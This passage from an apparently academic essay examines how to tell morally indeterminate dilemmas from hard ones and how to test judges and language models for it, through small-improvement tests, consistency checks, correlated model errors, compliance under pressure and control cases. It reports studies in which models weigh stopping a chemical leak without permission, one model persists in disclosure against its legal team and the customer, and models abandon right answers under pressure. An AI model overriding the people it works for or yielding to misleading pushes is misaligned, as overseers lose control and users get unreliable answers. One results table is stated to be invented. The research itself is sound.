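Espinoza (2008) argues in *The small improvement argument* that even if the judges know everything relevant, the test can't distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy caused by vague words like "better than". If every exchange rate from 15 to 40 is acceptable, as on Broome's view, one or the other of the two original programmes is better at each rate except 25. So Line 1 is false on almost every acceptable way of making "better" precise, even though neither programme is determinately better. Judges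 who understood this would hesitate over both 1,000 and 1,010 restorations, just as they would if the options were incomparable.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson rejects Espinoza's version of this objection, which relies on the mere possibility of indeterminacy. But he agrees that the small-improvement argument fails, because some of its comparisons may be indeterminate. He and Espinoza disagree about how to refute the argument, so their disagreement does little to support using the test as proof of incomparability.

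In *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism and Incomparability*, Flanigan and Halstead (2018) argue that if epistemicism is true, the options in these cases are comparable, and people have mistaken their ignorance of a ranking for the absence of one. They also argue that epistemicism rules out parity. Their reasoning is roughly that if every vague word has a sharp cut-off, there is one between programmes that are a good use of money and programmes that aren't. Some very different programmes will fall just on either side of it. The one that is a good use of money must be better than the one that isn't, even though anyone comparing them would see a typical case of parity. These conclusions depend on epistemicism, so someone who finds hidden cut-offs preposterous can ignore them.

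One can also believe in unknown rankings without relying on a theory of vagueness. Schulz (2023), in *Parity versus Ignorance*, argues that limits on our powers of discrimination and reflection explain hard choices better than parity does. One supporting argument, an "anti-luminosity" argument, aims to show that one option can be better without our being in a position to know it. Such arguments rely on tiny differences between cases. Suppose that 1,000 restorations are only just better than preventing 40 deaths, and 999 are not. A judge who believes that 1,000 is better would feel practically the same about 999 and be wrong. Even at 1,000, then, the judge is right partly by luck and so doesn't know that 1,000 is better. Schulz extends this claim of ignorance to moral decisions, especially close ones.

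This is persuasive about the last few people on either side of an exact cut-off, but less so if judges stay torn across a very wide range. On Broome's supposed range of rates, they would hesitate from 600 restorations (15 × 40) to 1,600 (40 × 40). If ignorance explains that hesitation, judges who know all the facts still can't place the answer within a factor of two and a half. They might be that ignorant, but someone should be able to say what they are missing.

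### Chang's reasons for doubting that ignorance is the problem

Chang accepts that some choices are hard because we lack information, but denies that this explains the paradigm cases, partly because we sometimes have authority over the answer. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and find neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but you still don't find it tastier than the sorbet. The comparison is about how they taste to you right now, and your own judgment more or less settles that. If the improvement is too slight to notice, Chang says, you can add more cream and some cinnamon until the pie is definitely better than before.

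Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) compares coffee with tea. Someone who blames ignorance has to claim that you can't know which tastes better to you. Jeff McMahan suggested, from his own experience with whiskeys, that this could happen because your memory of one drink fades before you taste the other. Chang answers that we could instead compare two dresses hanging side by side.

These are good examples, but nobody has this kind of authority over Case C. Whether restoring sight to 1,000 people is better than preventing 40 deaths doesn't depend on how it strikes the evaluator. The point about adding more cream doesn't apply to Case C either. More cream makes the new pie clearly better than the old one, just as 1,010 restorations are clearly better than 1,000, but the doubt was about how restoring sight compares with preventing deaths.

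For cases without such authority, Chang argues that we can be certain enough to act without having knowledge. You can be practically certain that you turned off the kitchen lights, and you might be just as certain that neither of two options is better and that they aren't equal. But Chang acknowledges that such certainty is harder to reach as the stakes rise. You would want to be much surer that you hadn't left a baby in the car, and the stakes in Case C are 40 lives.

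Chang's best example for moral dilemmas is an appointments committee comparing two philosophers, Aye and Bea. The members read everything the candidates have written, argue about it at length, consult experts around the world, and conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang thinks this investigation gives them positive evidence for their conclusion. Anyone who says the members simply don't know which candidate has shown more talent must explain why careful people so regularly make the same mistake.

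One possible explanation is that finding no difference after a careful search is evidence only that any difference is small. If so, a fairly large improvement in Aye's record should settle the matter. If the committee stayed torn after Aye published two more excellent books, the explanation would look much weaker, and Chang's view would look better. So the size of improvement that judges need is more informative than whether a tiny one changes their minds.

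Chang also has a version that doesn't depend on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. In it, the number of restorations increases from far too few to more than enough. It seems that two extra people could never take the sight programme from worse than preventing the deaths to better. But if some number were exactly equal to preventing the deaths, one fewer would be worse and one more would be better, and those programmes differ by only two people. So there must be a stretch where the sight programme is not better, worse or equal. Chang admits that this looks like the suspect reasoning about heaps of sand. Someone who thinks there is always an answer, even if we don't know it, will say that two people do make the difference somewhere, and that we can't tell where.

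### What staying torn can tell us

| What judges do after the improvement | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| They say that the improved option is now better | They had seen an exact tie, or something very close to one | Whether they were right to |
| They say that neither is better and the two aren't equal | They hadn't seen an exact tie | Incomparability, parity, vagueness, or a ranking they have missed |
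| They say that they can't tell | They are still unsure | All of these, and an exact tie |

The test is therefore useful for separating ties, which have a determinate answer, from other hard cases. But a researcher can't use it to tell whether Case C is beyond human judgment or morally indeterminate, because a judge can stay torn either way. Case A shows that this happens even when we can prove there is an answer.

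### How many lives justify taking one arm

Changing a case in small steps shows how far the hesitation extends. In Schoenfield's Amputations, the number of people saved by taking one person's arm rises from one to a billion, and some cases in between are plausibly borderline. The parent's choice in Case B belongs to the same type of series, except that the number of seconds varies instead of the number of lives.

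Chang thinks vagueness arises in series like this one. The example in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* is adding perfume to a pile of excrement one drop at a time. At some point it stops smelling disgusting, but where we draw the line among such similar smells is arbitrary. Chang contrasts this with hard choices between very different things, such as careers in banking and interior design. If Chang is right, hesitation is more likely to be a sign of vagueness in the middle of Amputations than in Case C. Someone who shares Broome's view would treat both as vague.

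Researchers first have to fix the details of the case. Suppose the person is a healthy adult who refuses, surgeons will operate under anaesthetic, and the operation is certain to save the others. The researchers then ask one judge ten questions, raising the number of lives saved tenfold each time, from 1 to a billion. Suppose the judge says "wrong" up to 100 lives, hesitates at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and says "permissible" from a million. More questions between 100 and 1,000, and between 100,000 and a million, will show more precisely where the hesitation begins and ends.

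The edges won't be sharp. A judge who is sure at 400 lives on Monday may hesitate over the same case on Thursday. Flanigan and Halstead point out that it is also hard to say which cases are hard. Researchers should therefore report each edge as a range, such as 300 to 600.

They should also find each judge's zone of hesitation before combining the answers. Suppose 100 judges all have sharp cut-offs, spread between 100 lives and a million. As the number of lives rises, the share who say "permissible" will climb gradually from 0 to 100%. The combined answers will look like one wide zone of hesitation, even though no judge hesitated.

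Some judges won't have a zone. A person who thinks taking the arm is always wrong will say so even at a billion. Schoenfield also mentions theories that only rank acts as better or worse, without using words like "permissible". Someone who holds such a theory may have precise views about every case in the series and still reject the question.

### If the zone shrinks

Suppose the judge hesitates whenever the number of lives is between 1,000 and 100,000. We then provide detailed accounts of how people live after losing an arm and the best arguments on each side, and the range of hesitation shrinks to between 5,000 and 20,000. The judge now says "wrong" at 2,000 lives and "permissible" at 50,000. If these new verdicts are right, those two cases had answers that the judge couldn't reach unaided. The case at 10,000 might still have no answer. One series can contain both kinds of dilemma, so researchers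 should classify the case at each number separately.

If the zone moves without shrinking, for example from between 1,000 and 100,000 lives to between 10,000 and a million, the judge has learned that losing an arm is worse than they thought, but is as hesitant as before.

A zone that disappears completely is suspicious, because the judge may have got tired of hesitating and adopted a rule, such as counting an arm as a thousandth of a life. The rule makes the answers precise in the same way a city's 30-second limit would in Case B. If several judges working separately end up with narrow zones around the same number, it is more likely that they discovered it. If one settles at 2,000 and another at 60,000, at least one of them has probably just picked a number.

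If the zone stays the same through several rounds of good help, the evidence for indeterminacy gets stronger, but only to the extent that the help was likely to work. A hidden cut-off of the kind Williamson believes in would also leave the zone unchanged, because none of this help could reveal it.

### A protocol for people and models

The same procedure works for both tests, with a few differences between human judges and AI models.

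1. Offer five answers for a comparison: the first option is better, the second is better, they are exactly equal, neither is better and they aren't equal, and "I can't tell". For a series like Amputations, offer "permissible", "wrong", "there is no answer" and "I can't tell".
2. Ask for a judgment and not a choice. Chang describes how someone who picks freely in hard cases can lose out. An agency might give up 1,010 restorations to prevent 40 deaths, then give that up for 1,000 restorations, and end up with less than it started with. Each pick may be reasonable, but a researcher who read them as judgments about which was better would find a contradiction.
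3. Start with a step that judges recognise as an improvement when they see the old and new versions side by side. In Case C, 10 people should be enough. Then increase it to 50, 200, 600 and so on until the verdict changes.
4. Improve each option in turn. Messerli and Reuter asked people torn between law and architecture how many extra holidays would decide it. Those who could improve the law career wanted 11.4 on average, and those who could improve the architecture career wanted 7.0. The gap suggests that people were leaning slightly towards architecture, which improving only one career would have hidden.
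5. Reverse the order in which the two options appear, and present the numbers in a series at random. Give some judges a rising series and others a falling one as well. If the edges of the zone differ, some of the answers come from the habit of repeating the last one.
6. Repeat every question. People remember their answers, so ask them about three times, weeks apart, among other dilemmas. A model can answer 20 times, ten in each order, in a fresh conversation each time so that it can't see its earlier answers. Use an ordinary temperature setting, because at the lowest setting a model mostly repeats itself whether or not it is torn.

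Asking the same question repeatedly helps distinguish steady indecision from noise. The results below are invented. Three models compared preventing 40 deaths with different numbers of sight restorations, and made each comparison 20 times. Each cell gives the number of answers that preventing deaths was better, that neither was better, and that restoring sight was better.

| People whose sight is restored | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
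|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 19, 1, 0 | 20, 0, 0 | 7, 6, 7 |
| 800 | 2, 18, 0 | 15, 1, 4 | 6, 7, 7 |
| 1,000 | 0, 20, 0 | 10, 1, 9 | 7, 7, 6 |
| 1,010 | 0, 20, 0 | 10, 0, 10 | 6, 8, 6 |
| 1,300 | 0, 18, 2 | 4, 1, 15 | 8, 6, 6 |
| 2,000 | 0, 1, 19 | 0, 0, 20 | 7, 6, 7 |

Model 1 is consistently undecided within a middle range but reaches a verdict above and below it. Model 2 behaves as if it had an exchange rate of about 25 and made occasional errors, more often when the options were close. Model 3 is guessing, since even doubling the number of restorations makes no difference. If researchers had tested only the 1,000-restoration case and forced a choice, all three models' answers could have split about evenly.

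Some models hardly ever say that neither option is better, just as most of the models that allocated a kidney rarely or never flipped a coin. Reversing the order of the options can still reveal a zone where a model seems to have no stable view. Suppose a model starts to prefer restoring sight at 700 people when that programme comes first, but only at 1,500 when it comes second. Between 700 and 1,500, it chooses whichever programme it reads first.

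Other models answer "neither" too easily, perhaps because they were trained to avoid taking sides. Researchers can check for this by asking the model whether 1,010 sight restorations are better than 1,000. If it answers "neither" here too, its "neither" answers when comparing sight with life aren't worth measuring.

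## Compare the answers of stronger and independent models

People may never get the help they need with some dilemmas, but AI models keep getting more capable. Suppose that weak models contradict themselves and one another about Case C, that stronger ones do so less, and that the strongest all settle on restoring sight. We would naturally infer that the case has an answer and that the better reasoners have found it, just as we would trust ten accountants who all got the same total for a long sum over ten students who got ten different ones.

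The inference relies on consistency and convergence. A model is *consistent* if it gives the same verdict when someone rewords or reorders a case without changing it morally. Models *converge* if they reach the same verdict. Each is evidence that a case has an answer only if it is more likely when there is an answer than when there isn't.

### Checks that need no known answer

Researchers can catch some of a model's mistakes without knowing the right answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, did this with a chess program that plays better than any human. In a position with no pawns and no possibility of castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who should win. Yet in some positions it changed the program's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%. At least one of the two estimates had to be wrong, though the check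 couldn't show which.

If questions are related in a certain way, their correct answers must be related in a matching way. For example, Argentina's chance of getting through the group stage of the World Cup must be at least as high as its chance of winning the tournament. In Case C, a model that prefers restoring sight to 1,000 people over preventing 40 deaths should also prefer restoring sight to 1,010 people over preventing 40 deaths.

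A violation proves that the model made a mistake, but passing the checks is weak evidence that its answers are right. A program that rated every chess position a draw would pass the rotation check. In chess, consistency tends to improve with ability. When Fluri and colleagues let the chess program they tested search eight times as many positions, its failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. But chess positions have correct evaluations, and the method assumes that a correct answer exists, so a good result can't be used as evidence that one does.

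Inconsistent verdicts may be a sign that a dilemma has no determinate answer. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where users judge who is at fault. Small edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about the same share that changed when the models were asked again without edits. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. Verdicts changed most often in morally ambiguous disputes, especially those where the model had blamed nobody.

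This fits the idea that models give inconsistent verdicts when there is no answer, but they would also do so when there is an answer if the considerations were finely balanced or hard to follow. The format of the task mattered even more than the story. When the researchers tried three ways of asking for a verdict, a model gave the same verdict all three times in only 35.7% of cases. Testing only small changes in wording would have made these models look much more consistent than they were.

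### Training a model to be steadier

If models became steadier only by getting closer to the right answers, training that made a model steadier should also make it more accurate. At Google DeepMind, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, found a case where this didn't happen. They trained Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, to write moral arguments that it would itself judge to be good:

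1. A larger model extracted dilemmas from four classic works, including *Les Misérables*. A logic program checked that a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both, and 156 of 185 dilemmas passed.
2. The small model argued each dilemma from five ethical standpoints, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and wrote eight answers for each.
3. The same model compared all 28 pairs of answers, reading each pair in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
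4. Training made answers like the winning ones more likely.

Nobody told the model which duty mattered more, so it was learning to argue well by its own standards. The researchers then gave it tests it hadn't trained on, including MoralChoice, the set of two-option scenarios with the lifeguard and the dying mother.

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios that changed with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
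| Fables for which the model picked the right moral out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Disputes in which it sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Advice posts in which it accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |

The model changed its verdicts less than half as often but became slightly worse at identifying the morals of fables, the only one of these tests with clear right answers. It also sounded more certain, using "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often.

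Four well-chosen examples in the prompt made the original model even steadier without any training. The order of the options changed only 2.1% of its verdicts on the ambiguous scenarios. But with these examples, it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts and called 32 of 587 clear scenarios irresolvable, up from 5.

The researchers tested one small model and ran each version of the training only once, though two variations gave the same broad result. Larger models might behave differently. Still, the experiment shows that a model can become much steadier on ambiguous cases without getting better at finding answers, so steadiness alone is poor evidence that those cases have answers.

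The same team compared the small model with one of 31 billion parameters as judges of 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people. The small judge had no steady preference in 33.5% of pairs, and the large one in only 10.7%. When there was a steady preference, it matched the human favourite 78.5% of the time for the small judge and 80.4% for the large one. These accuracy figures slightly understate the large judge's advantage, because it reached a preference on many more pairs. Over all pairs, it steadily picked the human favourite about 72% of the time, compared with 52% for the small one.

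The large judge was much steadier than the small one on pairs that people had rated close together. Changing the order reversed its preference in 16.6% of them, compared with 35.1% for the small judge. But the preferences that stayed the same matched the slight human favourite only 57.1% of the time for the large judge and 55.0% for the small one, not much better than chance.

### Two consistent models with opposite verdicts

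Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, propose four conditions that a model's verdicts should meet whatever values it has:

- *Verdict stability*: rewording a case doesn't change how often the model takes a given action.
- *Monotonicity*: as one morally relevant quantity increases, such as the harm from a leak, the rate at which the model takes the action may rise, fall or stay the same, but it doesn't go back and forth.
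- *Decisiveness*: the model takes the action nearly always or nearly never.
- *Pareto viability*: if everyone affected prefers one option and the people in charge permit it, the model chooses it.

Each condition has a score. If a model takes an action with probability *p*, its decisiveness is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), averaged over the levels of harm or other stakes. It scores 0 if it acts half the time, 0.64 if it acts 90% of the time and 1 if it always acts. Monotonicity is the net change in how often the model acts as the stakes rise, divided by the total of all the rises and falls along the way, with a correction for noise. A model that acts in 20%, 50%, 40%, 70% and 90% of runs as the stakes rise has a net change of 70 points and a total movement of 90, so it scores about 0.78. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so a zero on any condition makes the overall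 score zero.

The researchers tested nine models in three situations. The models had to decide whether to stop a chemical leak without permission, whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and whether to tell a finance customer about data policies or just send a link. Each situation had five wordings at each of five levels of stakes, and the models faced each combination 100 times. Further versions removed the conflict, to test Pareto viability.

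No model met all the conditions in all three situations. Average overall scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.75. For one model, rewording alone changed how often it acted by 99 percentage points. A model could also do well in one situation and poorly in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the finance customer.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 scored highest on the finance customer dilemma, at 0.81 and 0.80. Claude disclosed the information almost every time, while Kimi withheld it 85% to 90% of the time. One of them is consistently wrong if the dilemma has a right answer, but the scores fit equally well with it having none.

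Libert and colleagues warn that a model can do well on most of the conditions just by having a firm preference. Claude, for example, kept insisting on disclosure even after the legal team had found errors in the documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Decisiveness can also penalise sensible behaviour, since a model that picked at random between two exactly equal options would score zero even though neither pick would be a mistake.

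### One ranking of values or several

Another kind of consistency is *transitivity*. A model that judges cruelty worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than sacrilege, should judge cruelty worse than sacrilege. Otherwise no ranking of the three can represent its judgments.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models on violations of seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical safety. They presented each of the 21 possible pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices across the five models. They read off the probability each model gave each answer, so they didn't have to ask repeatedly.

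| What the model's choices had to fit | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time in every pair | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time in every pair | 8 of 60 (13%) |
| A mixture of several rankings | 13 of 60 (22%) |

The 60% is well above chance. If a coin toss decided each of the model's 21 choices, they would all fit a single ranking only about once in 400 tries. So the choices had some structure, but it depended heavily on the layout of the question. Swapping the order within each pair changed the ranking, or which choices broke transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

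Averaging each model's choices over severity and order hid all this. In the averages, four of the five models seemed to share much the same hierarchy, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. A researcher looking for convergence could easily have reported that rival companies' models had arrived at the same moral hierarchy. The team switched off step-by-step reasoning in all five models, so the results may not hold when models reason before answering.

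Transitivity doesn't show that a ranking is correct, or even that it is based on moral considerations. A model that always condemned whichever violation came later in the alphabet would be transitive. A cycle also doesn't prove that the model misjudged a case with an answer. As with the agency that kept picking between sight and lives, someone who has to choose between incomparable options can make a series of reasonable choices that form a cycle.

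Cycles can also come from mixing several rankings. Suppose a model ranks three options in the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found that a mixture like this generally predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking. The paper tested seven open models on Moral Machine dilemmas, jokes, and two factual tasks, comparing the populations of American cities and the half-lives of atoms.

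The table gives the effective number of rankings needed to describe some of the models. The number is close to 1 if a single ranking accounts for nearly all the choices.

| Model | Moral Machine | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

Several rankings can appear even when every comparison has an answer, so they aren't a reliable sign of moral indeterminacy. For city populations, OLMo needed nearly five rankings. DeepSeek ranked Denver, which is actually 19th, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. Chawla and colleagues attribute the multiple city rankings to confusion about particular cities, and the multiple moral rankings to different systems of value.

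A single ranking isn't a sign of knowledge either. The researchers suggest that models with little knowledge of half-lives may produce one uninformative ranking. Gemma 4 31B had one ranking for the Moral Machine, where people had between two and three. The most common human ranking, which accounted for 59% of choices, protected the vulnerable, while another, which accounted for 26%, favoured law-abiding, high-status people. Gemma's ranking resembled the more common one, so it may have found the right answer or only the most popular one.

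Wasson and colleagues found much less support for mixtures, perhaps partly because they required the probabilities to fit a mixture exactly, whereas Chawla and colleagues allowed for some random answers and compared predictions.

### Agreement when models share their mistakes

The case for trusting a panel goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each judge is right more than half the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the panel grows. With three independent judges who are each right 92% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

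Real models do worse than this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which response was better in each of 400 pairs with known answers. The three models come from different companies and averaged 92% accuracy, but their majority answer was right only 93.3% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so when one was wrong, the others often were too.

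A standard formula converts such a correlation into a number of effective independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three it gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the same formula for nine models from seven families, which had to say whether one sentence follows from another.

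| Panel | Models | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok, general responses (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same models, safety of responses (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Six leading and five weaker models, general responses (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

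When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. "Wrong" means that the models differed from the majority of 100 people, and Kohli acknowledges that on ambiguous sentences the majority's answer may be only a preference. But even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent voters. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

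Adding models of the same kind soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.39, the formula never gives more than about 2.6 votes, however large the panel is. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a related result about majority votes. In its mathematical model, each AI system has a hidden score for each question and makes a mistake when the score is too low. If every system is right 80% of the time and the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.5, the majority vote of an unlimited number of systems is still wrong about 12% of the time.

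Other studies have found the same problem in different subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. This weakens the hoped-for inference, which relies on the most capable models.

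*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports one of the highest figures, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

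### Where shared verdicts could come from

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests three reasons why models make the same mistakes. They learn from much of the same internet text, they go through similar training on human feedback, and they have similar designs. Each of these could also make models agree about a dilemma with no determinate answer. Suppose charities have published thousands of vivid stories about people who regained their sight, while early deaths mostly appear in statistics. Models from five companies might then all choose to restore sight in Case C. If the people who gave those companies feedback also liked hopeful answers, the models would agree even more strongly.

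Nobody has established how much each cause contributes. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with reinforcement learning on preferences, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so this kind of training alone doesn't seem to be enough to make models err together. Sharing a developer doesn't explain much either, since in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors in Kohli's panel, the two models came from different companies.

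Models already show high agreement on ethical questions. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that pairs of leading models gave the same ethical label 91.2% of the time, compared with 88.1% for human annotators. But the models and the people differed in the moral grounds they gave for their labels. The extra agreement could mean that models apply moral standards more carefully than people do, or that they learned from more similar material. Takemoto also found that larger models' verdicts tend to be closer to average human preferences, which would make the models agree more with one another even if the average were wrong.

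### What independence would require

Good judges' answers can't be completely unrelated, because they all respond to the same truth, just as two accurate thermometers in the same room agree. We should instead check whether their mistakes are related. If we know the correct answer and how hard the question is, learning that one model got it wrong shouldn't make us more confident that another did. If there is no correct answer, learning which option one model prefers shouldn't help us predict what another prefers.

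The last condition makes a big difference in Case C. Suppose we start out thinking the case is as likely to have an answer as not, and five models then give the same verdict. If there is an answer and each model independently has an 80% chance of finding it, all five will agree about 33% of the time. If there is no answer and each model picks at random, all five will agree only about 6% of the time. Their agreement therefore raises the chance that there is an answer from 50% to 84%.

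But suppose that similar training gives the models a shared leaning even when there is no answer, so that each has an 80% chance of choosing one particular option, and we can't tell in advance which. They will then agree 33% of the time whether or not there is an answer, so their agreement leaves the chance that there is one at 50%. Agreement among a hundred such models would also leave it at 50%.

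To get closer to independence, researchers would need models that learned from different bodies of text, perhaps from different moral traditions, and got their feedback from different people. They would also have to make sure none of the models had trained on another's answers. Choosing models from different companies isn't enough. Adding weaker models makes a panel more independent but may not improve it. The mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three leading models alone. If Case C is beyond human judgment, the weaker models are also the least likely to find its answer.

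Researchers can measure shared errors on questions with known answers, but the result may not apply to moral dilemmas. Models could make largely independent errors in chemistry and still have learned the same attitude to disability.

In a better experiment, researchers could train copies of a capable model to favour different but reasonable values, so that some initially chose restoring sight and others chose preventing deaths. They would then give each copy increasing time to reason, without access to the others' answers. If the copies moved steadily towards the same exchange rate between the two outcomes, their different starting values couldn't explain the convergence. On Gamester's expressivist account, this is roughly what we should expect if the question has a determinate answer. If each copy instead became more certain of its initial verdict, the extra reasoning would be making the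 models' answers more stable without bringing them closer together.

Even then, the copies would share whatever the original model had learned before the researchers trained them apart, so the experiment would be worth repeating with a model that had learned from different text. Case A doesn't need these precautions, because even if five models all used the same program to count kidney exchanges, we could confirm their answer by recounting.

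### Whether models yield more readily to good corrections

Someone who knows a subject should be easier to talk out of a mistake than out of a correct answer. Seeing this difference in a model might be a clearer sign that it is tracking an answer, because a model that always or never changes its answer when challenged won't show it.

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, measure the difference with a ratio they call compliance asymmetry:

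A = beneficial compliance rate / harmful compliance rate

The beneficial rate is the share of initially wrong answers that a model corrects when someone pushes it towards the right one. The harmful rate is the share of initially right answers that it abandons when someone pushes it towards a wrong one. If a model corrects 40 of 100 wrong answers and abandons 50 of 200 right ones, the rates are 40% and 25%, so A is 40/25, or 1.6. A value near 1 means that the model changes its answer about equally often whether the push is towards the right answer or a wrong one.

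The study covered nine models, none more recent than GPT-4o and Qwen3, and collected 972,000 responses to factual and moral questions with two options each. Sometimes a note told the model that experts favoured an option, and sometimes that most people did. The notes gave no reasons. These are the results for the most strongly worded notes:

| Questions | Right before any pressure | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Average A |
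|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 69.1% | 40.2% | 31.8% | 1.58 |
| Moral | 50.3% | 36.8% | 37.1% | 1.04 |

The average A is the mean of the nine models' separate ratios. Dividing the rates in the table gives different values, 1.26 and 0.99. GPT-4o's ratio of 3.26 raises the factual average a lot, while three of the nine models had ratios below 1 even on factual questions. More capable models had higher factual ratios but not higher moral ones. Asking the models to reason first made them give in more often on moral questions, and telling them to judge independently made them give in less often. Both effects held in both directions.

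Before any pressure, the models matched the moral labels only 50.3% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. The rates count only pushes away from a model's first answer, and the label decides only whether a push is called helpful or misleading. If the labels have nothing to do with how the models answer, the two rates should be about the same, and A should be close to 1. That may be a simpler explanation than the models having found answers to factual questions but not to moral ones, perhaps because moral questions have none.

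A ratio near 1 could therefore mean that the questions had no answers, that the models didn't know them, or that the labels or the format were flawed. The format is a plausible cause here, because in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* several models matched people's labels on more than 90% of items about commonsense morality, which was also one of the four topics in Kim and Flanigan's moral questions.

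The idea behind the ratio is still useful, especially if the corrections contain reasons. In Case A, researchers could truthfully tell some models that Plan 2's total counts one cycle twice, and falsely tell others that Plan 1's does. If models that could check the lists gave up a wrong verdict 90% of the time and a right one 5% of the time, the ratio A would be 18, which would be good evidence that they were following the facts.

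In Case C, researchers can't calculate A because they don't know which verdict is right. They could give models on each side equally careful arguments for the other side and see which verdict the models abandon more often. Suppose 60% of the models that favored preventing deaths change their verdict, but only 20% of those that favored restoring sight do. The case for restoring sight may be better, or all the models may have learned to favor it.

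## Check the tests on questions whose status is known

Researchers can help human judges, change a case slightly or compare models to sort dilemmas into those that seem to have an answer and those that don't. We can check each method by counting its mistakes on *control cases*, questions already known to have or to lack a determinate answer. We can't check it on Case C, because nobody knows which kind of dilemma that is.

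The controls have to include both questions that have a determinate answer and questions that don't. A method that called every question indeterminate would be right about every question without an answer, but it would be useless for Case C.

### Building a matched pair

Partial rankings are a simple source of controls. Suppose a flower show ranks four roses, a, b, c and d, and its only rules are that a ranks above b and b above c. Then a must rank above c, but the order of a and d is undetermined, because d could come first or last without breaking either rule.

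A judge could get the question about d right just by noticing that the rules never mention it. A better pair mentions all four roses both times and reverses one rule:

| Rules | Does a rank over d? |
|---|---|
| a over b, b over c, c over d | Yes, by following the chain |
| a over b, b over c, d over c | Nothing follows, since the orders a, b, d, c and d, a, b, c both fit |

The two versions use the same words and ask the same question, so a judge has to work out what follows from each. Each label also comes with a proof, which ethics usually lacks.

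If the rules reported Anna's taste in roses, she might well prefer a to d without having told us, and the question would then have an answer that we lacked the facts to find. To make a control question with no answer at all, we have to state in it that nothing except these rules settles the ranking.

### Models that fill the gap themselves

In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) ran a large set of controls like these in August. Some of their questions lack the information needed for an answer (epistemic indeterminacy). Others supply all the information but ask for a solution that doesn't exist (structural indeterminacy). They put 30 queries of each question type to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

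The clearest results came from comparing bundles. Suppose we know only how someone ranks 50 dishes. They should prefer their first and third choices to their second and fortieth, because the first bundle is better dish for dish. But the ranking doesn't show whether they would prefer their first and fortieth choices to their second and third.

When one bundle was better item by item, the models were right every time in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and ranking type, and 85% of the time in the other. When neither bundle was better in this way, no model recognised this more than 20% of the time, and in seven combinations the model never did. The models nearly always chose the bundle containing the single best item, even when the alternative was a bundle of 20 other items.

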